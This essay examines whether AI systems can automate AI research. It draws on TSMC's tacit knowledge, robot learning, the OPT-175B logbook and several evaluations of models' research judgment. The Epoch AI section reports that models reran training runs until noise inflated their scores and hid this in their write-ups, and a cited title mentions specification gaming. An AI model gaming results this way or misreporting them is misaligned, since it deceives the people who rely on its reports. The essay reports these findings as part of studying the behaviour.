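TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips, relied on moving people when it built a factory in Arizona. According to AmCham Taiwan's *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab* (2022), hundreds of American recruits began arriving in Taiwan in April 2021 for 12 to 18 months of training at an existing plant. In Taiwan the company could draw on thousands of engineers and decades of relationships with suppliers, but in Arizona it had to do many things "from scratch", according to a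 New York Times report quoted by the blog New Savanna (2024). The factory began volume production in late 2024, more than three years after the first recruits arrived in Taiwan.

Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reached a similar view of what such workers know. CSET's *Reshoring Chipmaking Capacity Requires High-Skilled Foreign Talent* recommends special visas for experienced employees of companies such as TSMC, on the grounds that their know-how spreads best through on-the-job training and mentorship. CSET's *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* adds that factories are often short of people competent at one specific job, as well as people with formal education.

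TSMC uses the same approach within Taiwan. A post on the industry forum SemiWiki relays an account by a former director of a TSMC factory. About halfway through the development of a new process, engineers from the factory work on the research line, give feedback, and later take the process back with them. The former director thinks Intel's lack of such an arrangement helps explain why one of its processes was four years late. This is one person's view of a competitor, but it fits with how TSMC staffed the Arizona factory.

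In *2023*, an essay published in 2026, the AI policy writer Dean Ball uses TSMC to argue that intelligence is not enough. The company has about 90,000 employees, and Ball holds that some of their knowledge exists only in the network they form, so no single employee has all of it and nobody can write it down. He regards this as a case of the economist Friedrich Hayek's "knowledge problem", in which the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among many people and never comes together in one place. TSMC also has information that Taiwanese law forbids it to publish. Ball expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, probably within a decade, but he does not think such a machine could work out TSMC's knowledge from first principles.

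This is a strong argument against the idea that a sufficiently intelligent system could run a chip factory after reading the internet. Ball's further claim, that nobody can write the knowledge down, needs more support than he gives it. Even if no employee knows everything, each piece of knowledge might still be possible to state. Suppose that 90,000 people each know a hundred useful things they have never told an outsider. No one could learn all nine million in a lifetime, but each would be relational knowledge in Collins's sense, and a machine could collect them a few at a time. Knowledge that exists only in the way people work together, such as how far one team trusts another's measurements, would be harder to collect.

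### What AI can speed up in hardware

An AI system can get better chips without knowing how to run a chip factory. Nvidia and other companies design chips that TSMC manufactures, and TSMC gives them written rules that describe what its process can make, such as how close together two wires can be. These rules contain the small part of TSMC's knowledge that a designer needs. An AI system can follow the same rules, and it can simulate and check a circuit before it is manufactured, so it could reduce the time engineers spend on a design.

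Manufacturing remains the slow step, because making chips takes months and building a new factory takes years. AI systems can help raise the yield of a new process by searching factory measurements for the causes of faults, but engineers usually have to make more chips to test a suggested cause.

A system that also took over the physical work would have to learn it by practice. The closest evidence on whether machines can improve themselves this way comes from robots. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of robot learning, most of them about handling objects. It found evidence that robots can improve their behavior, make later learning easier, and improve their learning procedures. In some studies, the part of the system that revises those procedures also gained new knowledge or tools. But none of the physical studies isolated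 a gain from recursion.

Luo and colleagues explain why this is harder for robots than for coding agents. Every trial takes robot time and wears out parts, and a person may have to put the objects back. If a sensor misses a failure, the robot learns to repeat the mistake. Restoring an earlier version of the software does not repair a broken object. When robots collect extra data by themselves, the gains are often modest and soon level off.

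A chip factory has far more controlled conditions and far more precise instruments than these laboratories, so it should be easier for a machine to tell what happened in a trial. But each trial is much slower and more expensive than an attempt to pick up a cup.

### Whether machines can learn what nobody can state

For most of the history of computing, programmers had to write rules for everything a computer did, so they could not automate a task if nobody could state its rules. In 2014 the economist David Autor called this obstacle "Polanyi's paradox". It helped explain why computers had taken over much routine clerical work but little work that requires flexibility and common sense. In the 1990s, MacKenzie likewise considered tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines.

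Machine learning has removed much of this barrier because a training program can produce a skill from examples without anyone stating a rule. Luo and colleagues describe a robot that learned to grasp from tens of thousands of its own attempts. They also describe robots that learned by imitating movements recorded while a person controlled the robot, without the person having to explain the movements.

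This mainly answers the problem of somatic knowledge. Collins thinks this kind of knowledge is tacit only because of the bodies people happen to have, which suggests that machines should be able to acquire it. In his example, a bicycle falls more slowly on the Moon, so a rider there would have more time to work out how to stay upright. A machine that can calculate a thousand corrections a second has the same advantage on Earth.

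Engineers can also build a skill into equipment. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, at first required a technician with what Dennis calls "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a standard machine and need only learn to use it. But buying equipment does not always remove the need for skill. Mackenzie and Spinardi report that Iraq bought advanced equipment for its weapons program before 1991 and then needed time to learn to operate it.

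Learning from examples has limits too. Luo and colleagues point out that a robot trained on demonstrations learns only about the situations in them. A small error can take it into a situation they don't cover, where it may have no good action to take, and a person then has to correct it. Suitable examples may also be unavailable. Developers could train language models on a vast public record of writing, but no comparable record exists of what chip engineers do when yield falls, and the companies that could make one have good reasons to keep it secret.

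A second reply is that when an AI system does a job, its developers can store every command it gives, every measurement it receives and every setting it changes, including those that seemed unimportant at the time. Such records help with relational knowledge that stays unwritten because nobody thinks to mention it. If machines had built all the TEA lasers, someone could have compared the records and found that the precision of the electrodes made little difference.

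But a record contains only what somebody chose to measure. If no instrument had measured the transformer's electrical property, it would have been missing from the logs just as it was from the articles. Companies can also keep their logs secret. A complete record of TSMC's factories would be extremely useful to a machine that TSMC owned, but nobody else could use it if the company refused to share it.

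The third reply is that once a machine has learned a skill, its owner can copy the skill, which then no longer depends on any person. The designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed would take their judgment with them when they died, but a trained model can stay in storage for decades and then work as before, if someone has kept hardware that can run it. Collins found that only people who had built a laser could pass on the skill of building one, whereas a computer that stores a model can pass on the model's skills without having them itself.

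Copying therefore removes much of the difficulty of passing on somatic knowledge, though a physical skill also depends on the machine that uses it. Luo and colleagues warn that an improvement may stop working when engineers replace a robot's gripper, and that a robot's calibration drifts over time. A skill learned in one chip factory might transfer best to a nearly identical one, which would give the machines' owners the same reason Intel has to copy everything exactly.

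None of these replies fully deals with collective knowledge. A log of the baker's movements does not contain the customers' expectations, and copying a model also copies its errors about them. Language models are the best evidence that machines can acquire some collective knowledge. In 1974 Collins compared acquiring tacit knowledge to learning a language, which people do by living among its speakers. Language models have learned to use languages fluently from text, although no one has ever written down all the rules for using one. They may have learned the results of social life without taking part in it, and they could fall behind when a group's habits change, but these limitations are much smaller than Collins's account would have led people to expect.

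Collective knowledge in his sense may also matter less in chipmaking than in baking, because instruments can check whether a chip works, while judging a loaf depends on people's opinions. Chipmaking still depends on unspoken knowledge of how thousands of engineers and suppliers work together. An AI system could learn some of this by joining in the work, as new employees do, so one that TSMC used in its own factories would have a far better chance of learning it than one that tried to recreate those factories from outside.

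## Whether AI systems have the judgment of an AI researcher

AI research requires many unwritten skills. An AI system should find them easier to learn than those of a chip factory, because AI research takes place largely on computers, which can record every command and result. But a team training a large model has to judge which problems will ruin the run, which results from small models will hold for a large one, and when to stop and go back to an earlier point. Papers usually describe the method that worked and leave out most of these judgments.

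In 2022, Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, and, unusually, released the team's logbook along with the code. *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, a post on a machine-learning forum, describes the logbook as 114 pages covering months of round-the-clock work by nine people. The team wanted to match GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the same size, and took most of its settings from OpenAI's paper, but it still had to make many decisions along the way.

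### What the OPT-175B team had to work out

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes the run, which used 992 chips for about two months. Hardware failures forced the team to restart training by hand at least 35 times and to take more than 100 machines out of service. According to *OPT-175B*, an outside analysis of the run, training was in progress only 52% to 59% of the time.

A broken machine is fairly easy to recognize, but the team had more trouble when the model's prediction error began to climb instead of falling. A training program regularly saves a copy of the weights, known as a checkpoint. The team could usually recover by going back to an earlier checkpoint and making smaller changes to the weights at each step, but it had to choose a checkpoint saved before the fault appeared, or the error would climb again.

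The team noticed two warning signs when training went wrong. The scaling factor that keeps very small numbers from rounding to zero tended to collapse, and activity in the network's last layer suddenly rose. So the team restarted from checkpoints where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activity fell. It also tried remedies that didn't work. For example, it switched to a simpler method of updating the weights, saw progress level off, and switched back. Such mistakes use a lot of computing time at this scale. One day on 992 chips comes to about 24,000 GPU-hours, 1.5 times the total used by the synthetic-data project in *It's All Training*.

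Small experiments can prevent some of these mistakes. The team left out several collections of text partly because they tended to destabilize a model with 1.3 billion weights. It assumed that the same text would cause trouble in a model more than 130 times as large. Such assumptions can be wrong, and a talk about the run, given at the engineering conference series @Scale, dealt partly with the limits of applying small-scale results to large models. Choosing the right small experiments also saves a great deal of compute, because the experiments before a final run can use ten times as many resources as the run itself, according to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*.

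A published recipe can also omit the reason for a choice. The OPT paper lists the mathematical function that the model's neurons use. According to *Lessons from OPT logbook*, a reader's notes, the team chose this function because it couldn't get a newer one to work with low-precision arithmetic. A team without this problem might want to choose differently, but would not learn that from the paper.

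Most of this was relational knowledge in Collins's sense, which people can state once they notice it. Engineers have since built some of it into software. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 405 billion weights, the run failed 419 times in 54 days, and automatic systems handled about 99% of the recoveries. But people still teach the craft from experience. Argonne National Laboratory's training slides, *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), offer "lessons-learned, not a survey" from runs on the laboratory's own supercomputers.

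An AI system that has read the logbook could look for the same warning signs. But a new network design may fail in new ways, and working out which of the hundreds of measurements matters then takes judgment as well as knowledge of past runs.

### Why many people consider judgment the missing ingredient

Research judgment is skill at choosing problems and experiments, knowing which results to trust, and abandoning approaches that won't work. AI researchers often call it "taste". *TastyBench*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, divides it into strategic taste, which is choosing a goal, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to pursue it. Deciding to look for a new way to train coding agents would be strategic, while deciding which of five ideas to try first, and whether a disappointing result rules an idea out, would be tactical.

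Judgment gets attention partly because AI systems already do much of the other work. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that a large gap remains in choosing goals. The company thinks people still have an advantage in judgment "for now".

Judgment also matters because compute is scarce. A team that needs 10 experiments to find a useful change gets twice as much from the same chips as a team that needs 20. Copying an AI system a million times does not provide this advantage, because copies that choose experiments badly will compete for the same chips to run bad experiments.

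### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested Claude's judgment using sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour that set the work back. It gave various Claude models only the session up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another instance of Claude, which was also given the session's outcome, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's actual choice was better.

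Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the researchers went wrong, so these results do not mean that Claude had better judgment than they did. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

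Anthropic ran this second test to check whether the judge was biased towards Claude, and the result suggests that the judge did not simply favour Claude's answers. But hindsight could have affected both tests. The judge had the outcome of the researcher's step, which was bad in the first set and good in the second, but it had no outcome for the model's proposal because nobody carried it out. Comparing the model with the researcher overall would also require knowing how common each kind of moment is. If they were equally common, a model that won 64% of one kind and 20% of the other would win about 42% in total. The improvement between models is more informative than either figure, because all the models faced the same 129 moments.

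A better test would be to carry out the model's choices and see what happens. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this in *TasteVal* with eight new AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning a model. To separate judgment from programming skill, they divided the work between two agents. The model under test described an experiment in words, read the results and decided what to try next. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one chip for up to 40 hours and had to finish within five days.

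Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task, using the same coding agent and the same budget. The researchers compared each model with the best expert attempt, using a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needed to reach a given score / compute the model needed to reach it

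A model that took 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 hours would have a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay. The leading models' multiplier had doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and about every three months since.

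The quality of the final results improved much more slowly. The margin by which a model's final score exceeded a simple baseline doubled only every 14.6 months, and its growth showed no sign of speeding up. The two trends are compatible because scores usually rise more slowly as an attempt goes on. If an expert reaches a score of 90 after 20 hours and 100 after 40, a model whose score is 11% higher at every point would reach 100 after 20 hours. It would have a multiplier of 2 even though its final score was only 11% better. A large saving in compute therefore doesn't necessarily lead to a much better successor.

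The records of the attempts also show some weaknesses in the models' judgment. The best human experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tended to combine several training runs in one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through.

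Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the literature in the 540 model submissions they examined, or in about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the most efficient runs. The human experts didn't invent anything new on these tasks either. Most of their submissions, like those of the stronger models, combined known methods. The tasks therefore reveal little about whether people are better at invention, but they show that one can do very well at this kind of research without inventing anything.

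Giving a model more time to think seemed to help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran, it often predicted the results and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its multiplier rose by 38%, though the uncertainty range included zero gain.

### Inventing a method

A research team sometimes needs an idea that nobody has published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether models can produce one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI then compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method.

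By a generous count, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for this, and even that gain seemed to come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Neither write-up properly disclosed this, and Sol's omitted it entirely. The models' reasoning showed that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores.

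Newer models, whose training data probably included the human paper, still fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a method based on a partial version of the published one. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the published method but gave up after several experiments went badly. Since the method does work, the model must have implemented or tested it poorly, then wrongly concluded that the method was at fault. A researcher with good judgment would consider the possibility of a faulty implementation or test before dropping the idea.

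The comparison is hard on the models in one respect. People try many ideas that fail, and Epoch AI chose a method that had succeeded. Another human team with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched it either. The test also covers only one invention so far. And Fable 5's result may understate what Anthropic's models could do, because the company deliberately limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

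Other experiments suggest that newer models are starting to do more than adjust settings. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that, in a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, Claude Fable introduced new ideas, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by shortening the training schedule. The company Prime Intellect found large differences between models in how they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results. But none of its runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled published ones.

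### Recognizing that an approach has failed

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects, where the agents had no score to guide them. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training examples. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 worth of model use for each question, plus chips for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for the conference.

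The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. In a survey Kirgis and colleagues conducted beforehand, nine of the eleven coauthors who answered on this point had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

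The human authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small datasets, some of which they had made up themselves, and dropped the ideas when the results were poor. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that its goal could not be achieved. The reviewer called the step from a few failed attempts to this conclusion "a huge leap".

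Criticism made little difference. Both agents repeatedly had a second agent review their drafts. Its reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. One outside AI reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave this lenient verdict too much weight. They responded to the objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The agents could evidently get useful criticism, but they gave the most damaging objections no more weight than minor ones.

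Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent found a better, real-world dataset, but otherwise showed many of the same weaknesses. It spent its $3,000 in little more than two days, most of it before it began testing its chosen approach on a larger scale.

The study is small and has several weaknesses. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They had also spent months on the research, while the agents had six days. More time would probably not have made these papers succeed, because the agents did not use the time they had. Each agent had to produce a paper, so it could not simply report that it had failed. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

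A researcher also has to choose a question, which none of these tests required. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) come closer to testing this in *TASTE*. They asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and compared the answers with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, while guessing would give 50%. *TASTE* estimates that a human expert would agree on 77%. But in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader got confirmation that the experts agreed with one another more often than chance only after they had discussed their differences, which the models had no opportunity to do. If experts disagree this much at first, it is hard to say what the right answer is, or to train a model to give it.

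Models are also unreliable judges of whether an idea is new. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* found that small changes in the test setup can produce very different verdicts.

### Why the results differ

Part of the difference between these results is due to newer models. Jaffe and Sherburn's best model was Opus 5.5, while Kirgis and colleagues used the older Opus 4.8. But Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Opus 4.8 and found a multiplier of 0.84, close to that of the best human experts. The same model could therefore nearly match an expert at choosing experiments within a set problem and still write a paper that experts firmly rejected.

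The main difference is how much of the problem people had already solved for the model. In TasteVal, they had chosen the goal, the data and a score that usually took less than ten minutes to calculate, so a model could soon tell from the score if it had chosen a bad direction. In the open-ended projects, a poor result could mean that the idea was wrong, that the test was too small or that the agent had asked the wrong question. The agent had to decide which explanation was right without a metric that could determine the answer.

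Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation. For four of their tasks, they told the model that a hidden score existed but not how they calculated it, and they withheld the data for checking progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With so few tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The human experts had also worked with the score visible, so the comparison is unfair to the models. Still, the multipliers fell by about half, as one would expect if much of a model's apparent judgment came from fast, reliable feedback.

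Epoch AI's test did provide a score, but it started from a strong method that known techniques and careful adjustment could not improve much. TasteVal deliberately used a weak starting point, which left plenty of room for improvement with known methods. The same model can therefore look like an expert on one test and a beginner on another.

In both of the less successful tests, the AI systems gave up on good ideas after a few bad results. Fable 5.1 dropped a method that works, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents dropped their best ideas. A good researcher persists when a weak test fails and gives up when a strong one does. Agents that give up too readily in the first case and not readily enough in the second may be making the same mistake in both, which is to misjudge how much an experiment has shown.

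### Whether incremental progress requires this judgment

Anthropic argues that AI research may depend less on this judgment than people think. Ideas such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appear only once every few years. In between, researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this kind of work. Even if AI systems never learned to choose research directions well, people could concentrate on that choice and each supervise far more work than before. Anthropic therefore expects progress to keep accelerating whether or not AI systems acquire this judgment.

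TasteVal supports the first part of this argument, since the experts got their results by combining known methods and the best model did so more efficiently. People also get more done with better models. In a pilot experiment on speeding up a training program, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that people using Claude Fable 5 took 4.4 hours to reach a result that took eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6. If a successor needs to be only slightly better than the model before it, many small improvements may be enough to produce it.

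But incremental work also takes judgment, as the OPT-175B run shows. The team was repairing an existing recipe, and its most important decisions were about which warning signs to trust. Judging noise is especially important in such work, because a process that mistakes luck for improvement may fill the recipe with useless or harmful changes. An AI system could avoid this by repeating its experiments, but that would use up some of the compute it had saved by choosing them well.

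Anthropic's experience also suggests that judgment becomes more valuable as other work gets easier. It reports that its employees, with Claude's help, now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. People are discouraged from trying weak ideas when an experiment takes a week to program, but when it takes ten minutes, someone has to choose which of hundreds of experiments to run on the same chips. If only humans can make that choice well, the need for their judgment will limit how much research can speed up.

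It is not publicly known how often leading companies need the harder kinds of judgment. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of the work at these companies is open-ended research and how much is improving well-defined scores. If most of it is improving scores, the rejected papers matter less to whether AI systems can build a successor. The proportion may also change. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the rapid gains on their tasks came from fairly shallow improvements and could slow if further progress requires new ideas.

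### Whether AI systems can learn it

Anthropic also argues that research judgment may be "just another AI capability", which models lack for a while and then acquire. The company compares it to explaining why a joke is funny, which models once could not do. Models have improved on Anthropic's next-step test and on TasteVal, which fits this view. Jaffe and Sherburn add that developers may not yet be training models specifically for judgment. If so, these gains are a side effect of general progress, and deliberate training could bring more.

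Predicting the results of experiments would be an obvious skill to train, because a model that can predict an experiment's result need not run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models do this, using 1,173 experiments from their earlier runs. A model read the task, the earlier experiments and their scores, and predicted the next score. The best models had closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and making the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. At the current rate of improvement, models would close 90% of that gap by about October 2030.

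Developers can produce a lot of practice material of this kind. A human researcher sees the results of perhaps a few thousand experiments in a career, while a model could train on tens of thousands in a single run. Each experiment's result supplies the correct answer, so no one has to judge it. But most of these experiments would have to be small. One of the most valuable things an experienced team knows is which small results will hold for large models, and no company can train thousands of models at full scale just to teach this to another model.

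Choosing a research direction is even harder to practice, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good. Researchers have begun to train models to predict which papers a field will publish or cite. Publication and citation records are plentiful, but they reflect fashion as well as merit, and they leave out the projects that nobody tried.

Judgment can also become outdated. The online essay *Research is exploration* points out that skill at choosing experiments may lose its value as the field moves on, and that this would limit what a model could gain from reading every textbook and expert interview. Someone who learned from the OPT-175B run which text destabilized training would have to check whether this still held for a different network. An AI system that builds a series of successors would face this problem repeatedly, since each successor could make some of its experience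 obsolete. It would need to keep learning from new experiments, as human researchers do.

Anthropic says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce the judgment to choose which problems to work on. In one of its scenarios, more compute and data are not enough to turn a competent researcher into a great one, and progress stalls until somebody has a new idea. Anthropic considers this unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving so far. However, the abilities that are easiest to measure are also the easiest for developers to train.

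## Human limits that machines do not share

An AI system with no better research judgment than a person could still get more done, because computers lack many of the limits of human bodies. Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) all list such limits. AI Impacts reprinted Bostrom's passage as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Most of the differences they describe are real, but some of the largest numbers they give have little to do with how fast a system can do research.

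### Signal speed and thinking speed

According to Bostrom, a neuron in the brain fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor goes through about two billion clock cycles a second, ten million times as many. Nerve signals travel at 120 meters per second or less, while computers can send signals by light, at 300 million meters per second. If a signal must make a round trip within a hundredth of a second, two parts of a brain can be at most 60 centimeters apart, but two parts of a computer system can be 1,500 kilometers apart.

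Neither speed ratio shows how much faster a machine thinks than a brain does. Billions of neurons work at the same time, so the brain can do a great deal in a few steps. Bostrom estimates that anything the brain does in under a second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps. A chip has fewer parts working at once, so it has to use much of its speed to make up the difference.

The rate at which people and models produce text is a better comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* puts that model's output at 62.2 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis gives 54 for GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Claude Opus 5. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so Fable 5.1 writes about 2,800 words a minute. People speak at about 150 words a minute and typically type at about 40, so the model is about 19 times as fast as speech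 and 70 times as fast as typing. At this rate, a two-billion-cycle chip runs more than 40 million cycles for each word, while a speaker's neurons have time to fire only about 80 times per word, which accounts for most of the missing ten-millionfold advantage.

Researchers also measure human output in bits, which count only the part of a message that a reader could not have predicted. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that they do this for typing by combining the number of characters per second with the information in each character. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives a figure of about 1.3 bits per letter for English. A very fast typist who presses ten keys a second therefore produces about 13 bits per second, while Fable 5.1 produces about 320, assuming four characters per token. Speech carries about 39 bits per second in each of 17 languages, because languages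 that are spoken faster carry less information per syllable. By this measure, the model is only about eight times as fast as a speaker.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a survey in which Zheng and Meister estimated that people take in about a billion bits per second through their senses but produce only about ten through their behavior. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski objected that the ten-bit limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the nervous system. AI research is mainly deliberate thought, so the limit may still apply to the people who do it.

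Writing speed is only a rough guide to thinking speed. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning to reach a conclusion that an expert sees immediately, and an expert may think for an hour before writing one line. But even a small speed advantage adds up. Sotala points out that a mind 10% faster gains more than an extra month every year.

### Brain size and memory

The human brain has somewhat under 100 billion neurons, with about 100 trillion connections between them. The size of the skull and the body's energy supply keep it from growing much larger. Yudkowsky notes that our ancestors' brains took about five million years to triple in size relative to their bodies, and that the region behind the forehead grew sixfold in that time, relative to what is expected in a primate. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows sixfold in less than four years, and a project with enough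 money can buy six times as many chips without waiting.

More hardware probably helps intelligence but does not guarantee it, because design matters too. Sotala cites studies in which brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among people and across species, but a sperm whale's brain is about five times as large as a person's. Larger models also need more computation for every word they generate, which leaves less for running other copies.

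People can hold only four or five items in mind at once, while Claude Opus 5 can take in up to a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. Bostrom warns against comparing human working memory directly with a computer's memory, and a model's input is perhaps more like books open on a researcher's desk. The model can consult all of them within seconds, which is useful for finding a bug that involves several distant parts of a large program, though it may still overlook the important sentence.

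It is less clear whether people or AI models have the larger long-term memory. Bostrom quotes an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, while *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives 100 billion to a trillion. A model with 32 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 500 billion bits, which is 500 times the first estimate but within the range of the second.

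### Fatigue and lifespan

Brains tire after a few hours of work and begin to decline after a few decades. A machine that never stops works 4.2 times as many hours as a person who works 40 hours a week. Sotala imagines copying a digital mind while it is rested and restoring that copy whenever the mind tires. Similarly, when an agent's record of past work becomes long and confused, developers can already replace the agent with a new copy that has only a short summary of that record.

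A system that never gets bored may still give up on a difficult problem. Kirgis and colleagues found that their research agents abandoned promising ideas early.

A long working life is valuable to people partly because they learn from it. Today's models generally have fixed weights once training ends, as Genewein and colleagues note, so a copy does not build up skill as a researcher does over a career. It can leave notes for later copies, and developers can use records of its work to train the next model. Without these notes or records, a copy could run for years and still start each new task with no more experience than it began with.

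### Communication between people

Researchers in a group have to spend much of their time explaining things to each other. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs 20 minutes to read a colleague's 5,000-word report. A copy of Fable 5.1 could write the report in under two minutes, and another copy could read it within seconds. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of managers.

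Machines could also share what they learn without putting it into words. If identical copies learn from different tasks, a training program can average the changes to their weights and give every copy the result. Bostrom imagines a billion copies doing this every hour, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. The copies would have to keep learning and store what they learn in the same format. Agents that exchange written messages benefit from fast reading but not from direct memory transfer.

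Sotala adds that people misunderstand one another because they attach slightly different concepts to the same words, and that large groups cooperate badly when each member gains by leaving the work to others. Copies of one model should misunderstand one another less often, and their developers could give them a common goal.

But slow communication may also have helped people. Genewein and colleagues describe Neil Lawrence's argument that it forced people to develop compact ideas about the world and one another. A machine that can exchange raw data might never need such ideas. Genewein and colleagues reply that models seem to learn at least some of these ideas from human writing.

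### Adding 10,000 researchers

Raising and educating a person to do skilled work takes two to three decades. Sotala cites $216,000 to $252,000 as the cost of raising an American child to 18, at prices from around 2010. But once someone has trained a model, anyone with the file and enough chips can run another copy.

Suppose a company wants 10,000 more AI researchers and starts with people who have just finished a first degree. If each needs five years of doctoral training at $80,000 a year, the training costs $4 billion. If each then costs $300,000 a year to employ, the company pays another $3 billion every year.

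Now suppose the company instead runs copies of a model, each using one chip and writing 62.2 tokens per second without stopping, or about 5.4 million tokens a day. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $40 per million output tokens, so each copy's writing costs $215 a day. Assume that for every 1,000 tokens a copy writes, it also reads 1,000 new ones, at $8 per million, and rereads 100,000 stored ones, at $0.20 per million. Each copy then costs about $365 a day in total, or $133,000 a year.

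| | 10,000 people | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Time to add them | 5 years | hours to weeks |
| Cost of training them | $4 billion | hundreds of millions of dollars, once |
| Cost per year | $3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Hours of work per week | 40 each | 168 each |

Adding the copies takes hours if the company already has the chips and weeks if it has to install them, according to Genewein and colleagues. Different assumptions could easily reverse the order of the yearly costs, for example if each copy needed a more expensive model or had to read much more, but they could not plausibly close the gap between weeks and years. The company also pays to train the model only once, however many copies it runs, whereas each additional doctorate costs as much as the first.

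Genewein and colleagues compare this with chipmaking, where keeping up the steady improvement of chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They estimate that the combined effect of better chips, more spending and more efficient software is growing about tenfold each year. If so, in little more than a year a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers as it can today, at the same cost.

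All this assumes that a copy can do a researcher's job. If the model has poor research judgment, so do all 10,000 copies.

Even when a model is good at a task, its copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that n copies each estimate how well a training run will turn out, and that the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical). Averaging all the estimates is then only as accurate as averaging this number of independent ones:

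n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the errors of 10,000 copies have a modest correlation of 0.1, averaging their answers is about as accurate as averaging 10 independent ones. People who trained at the same universities also share mistakes, but they have had different lives and careers. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question whether identical models with different instructions can gain from working together as human specialists do. A company could also use several different models, or train copies on different work.

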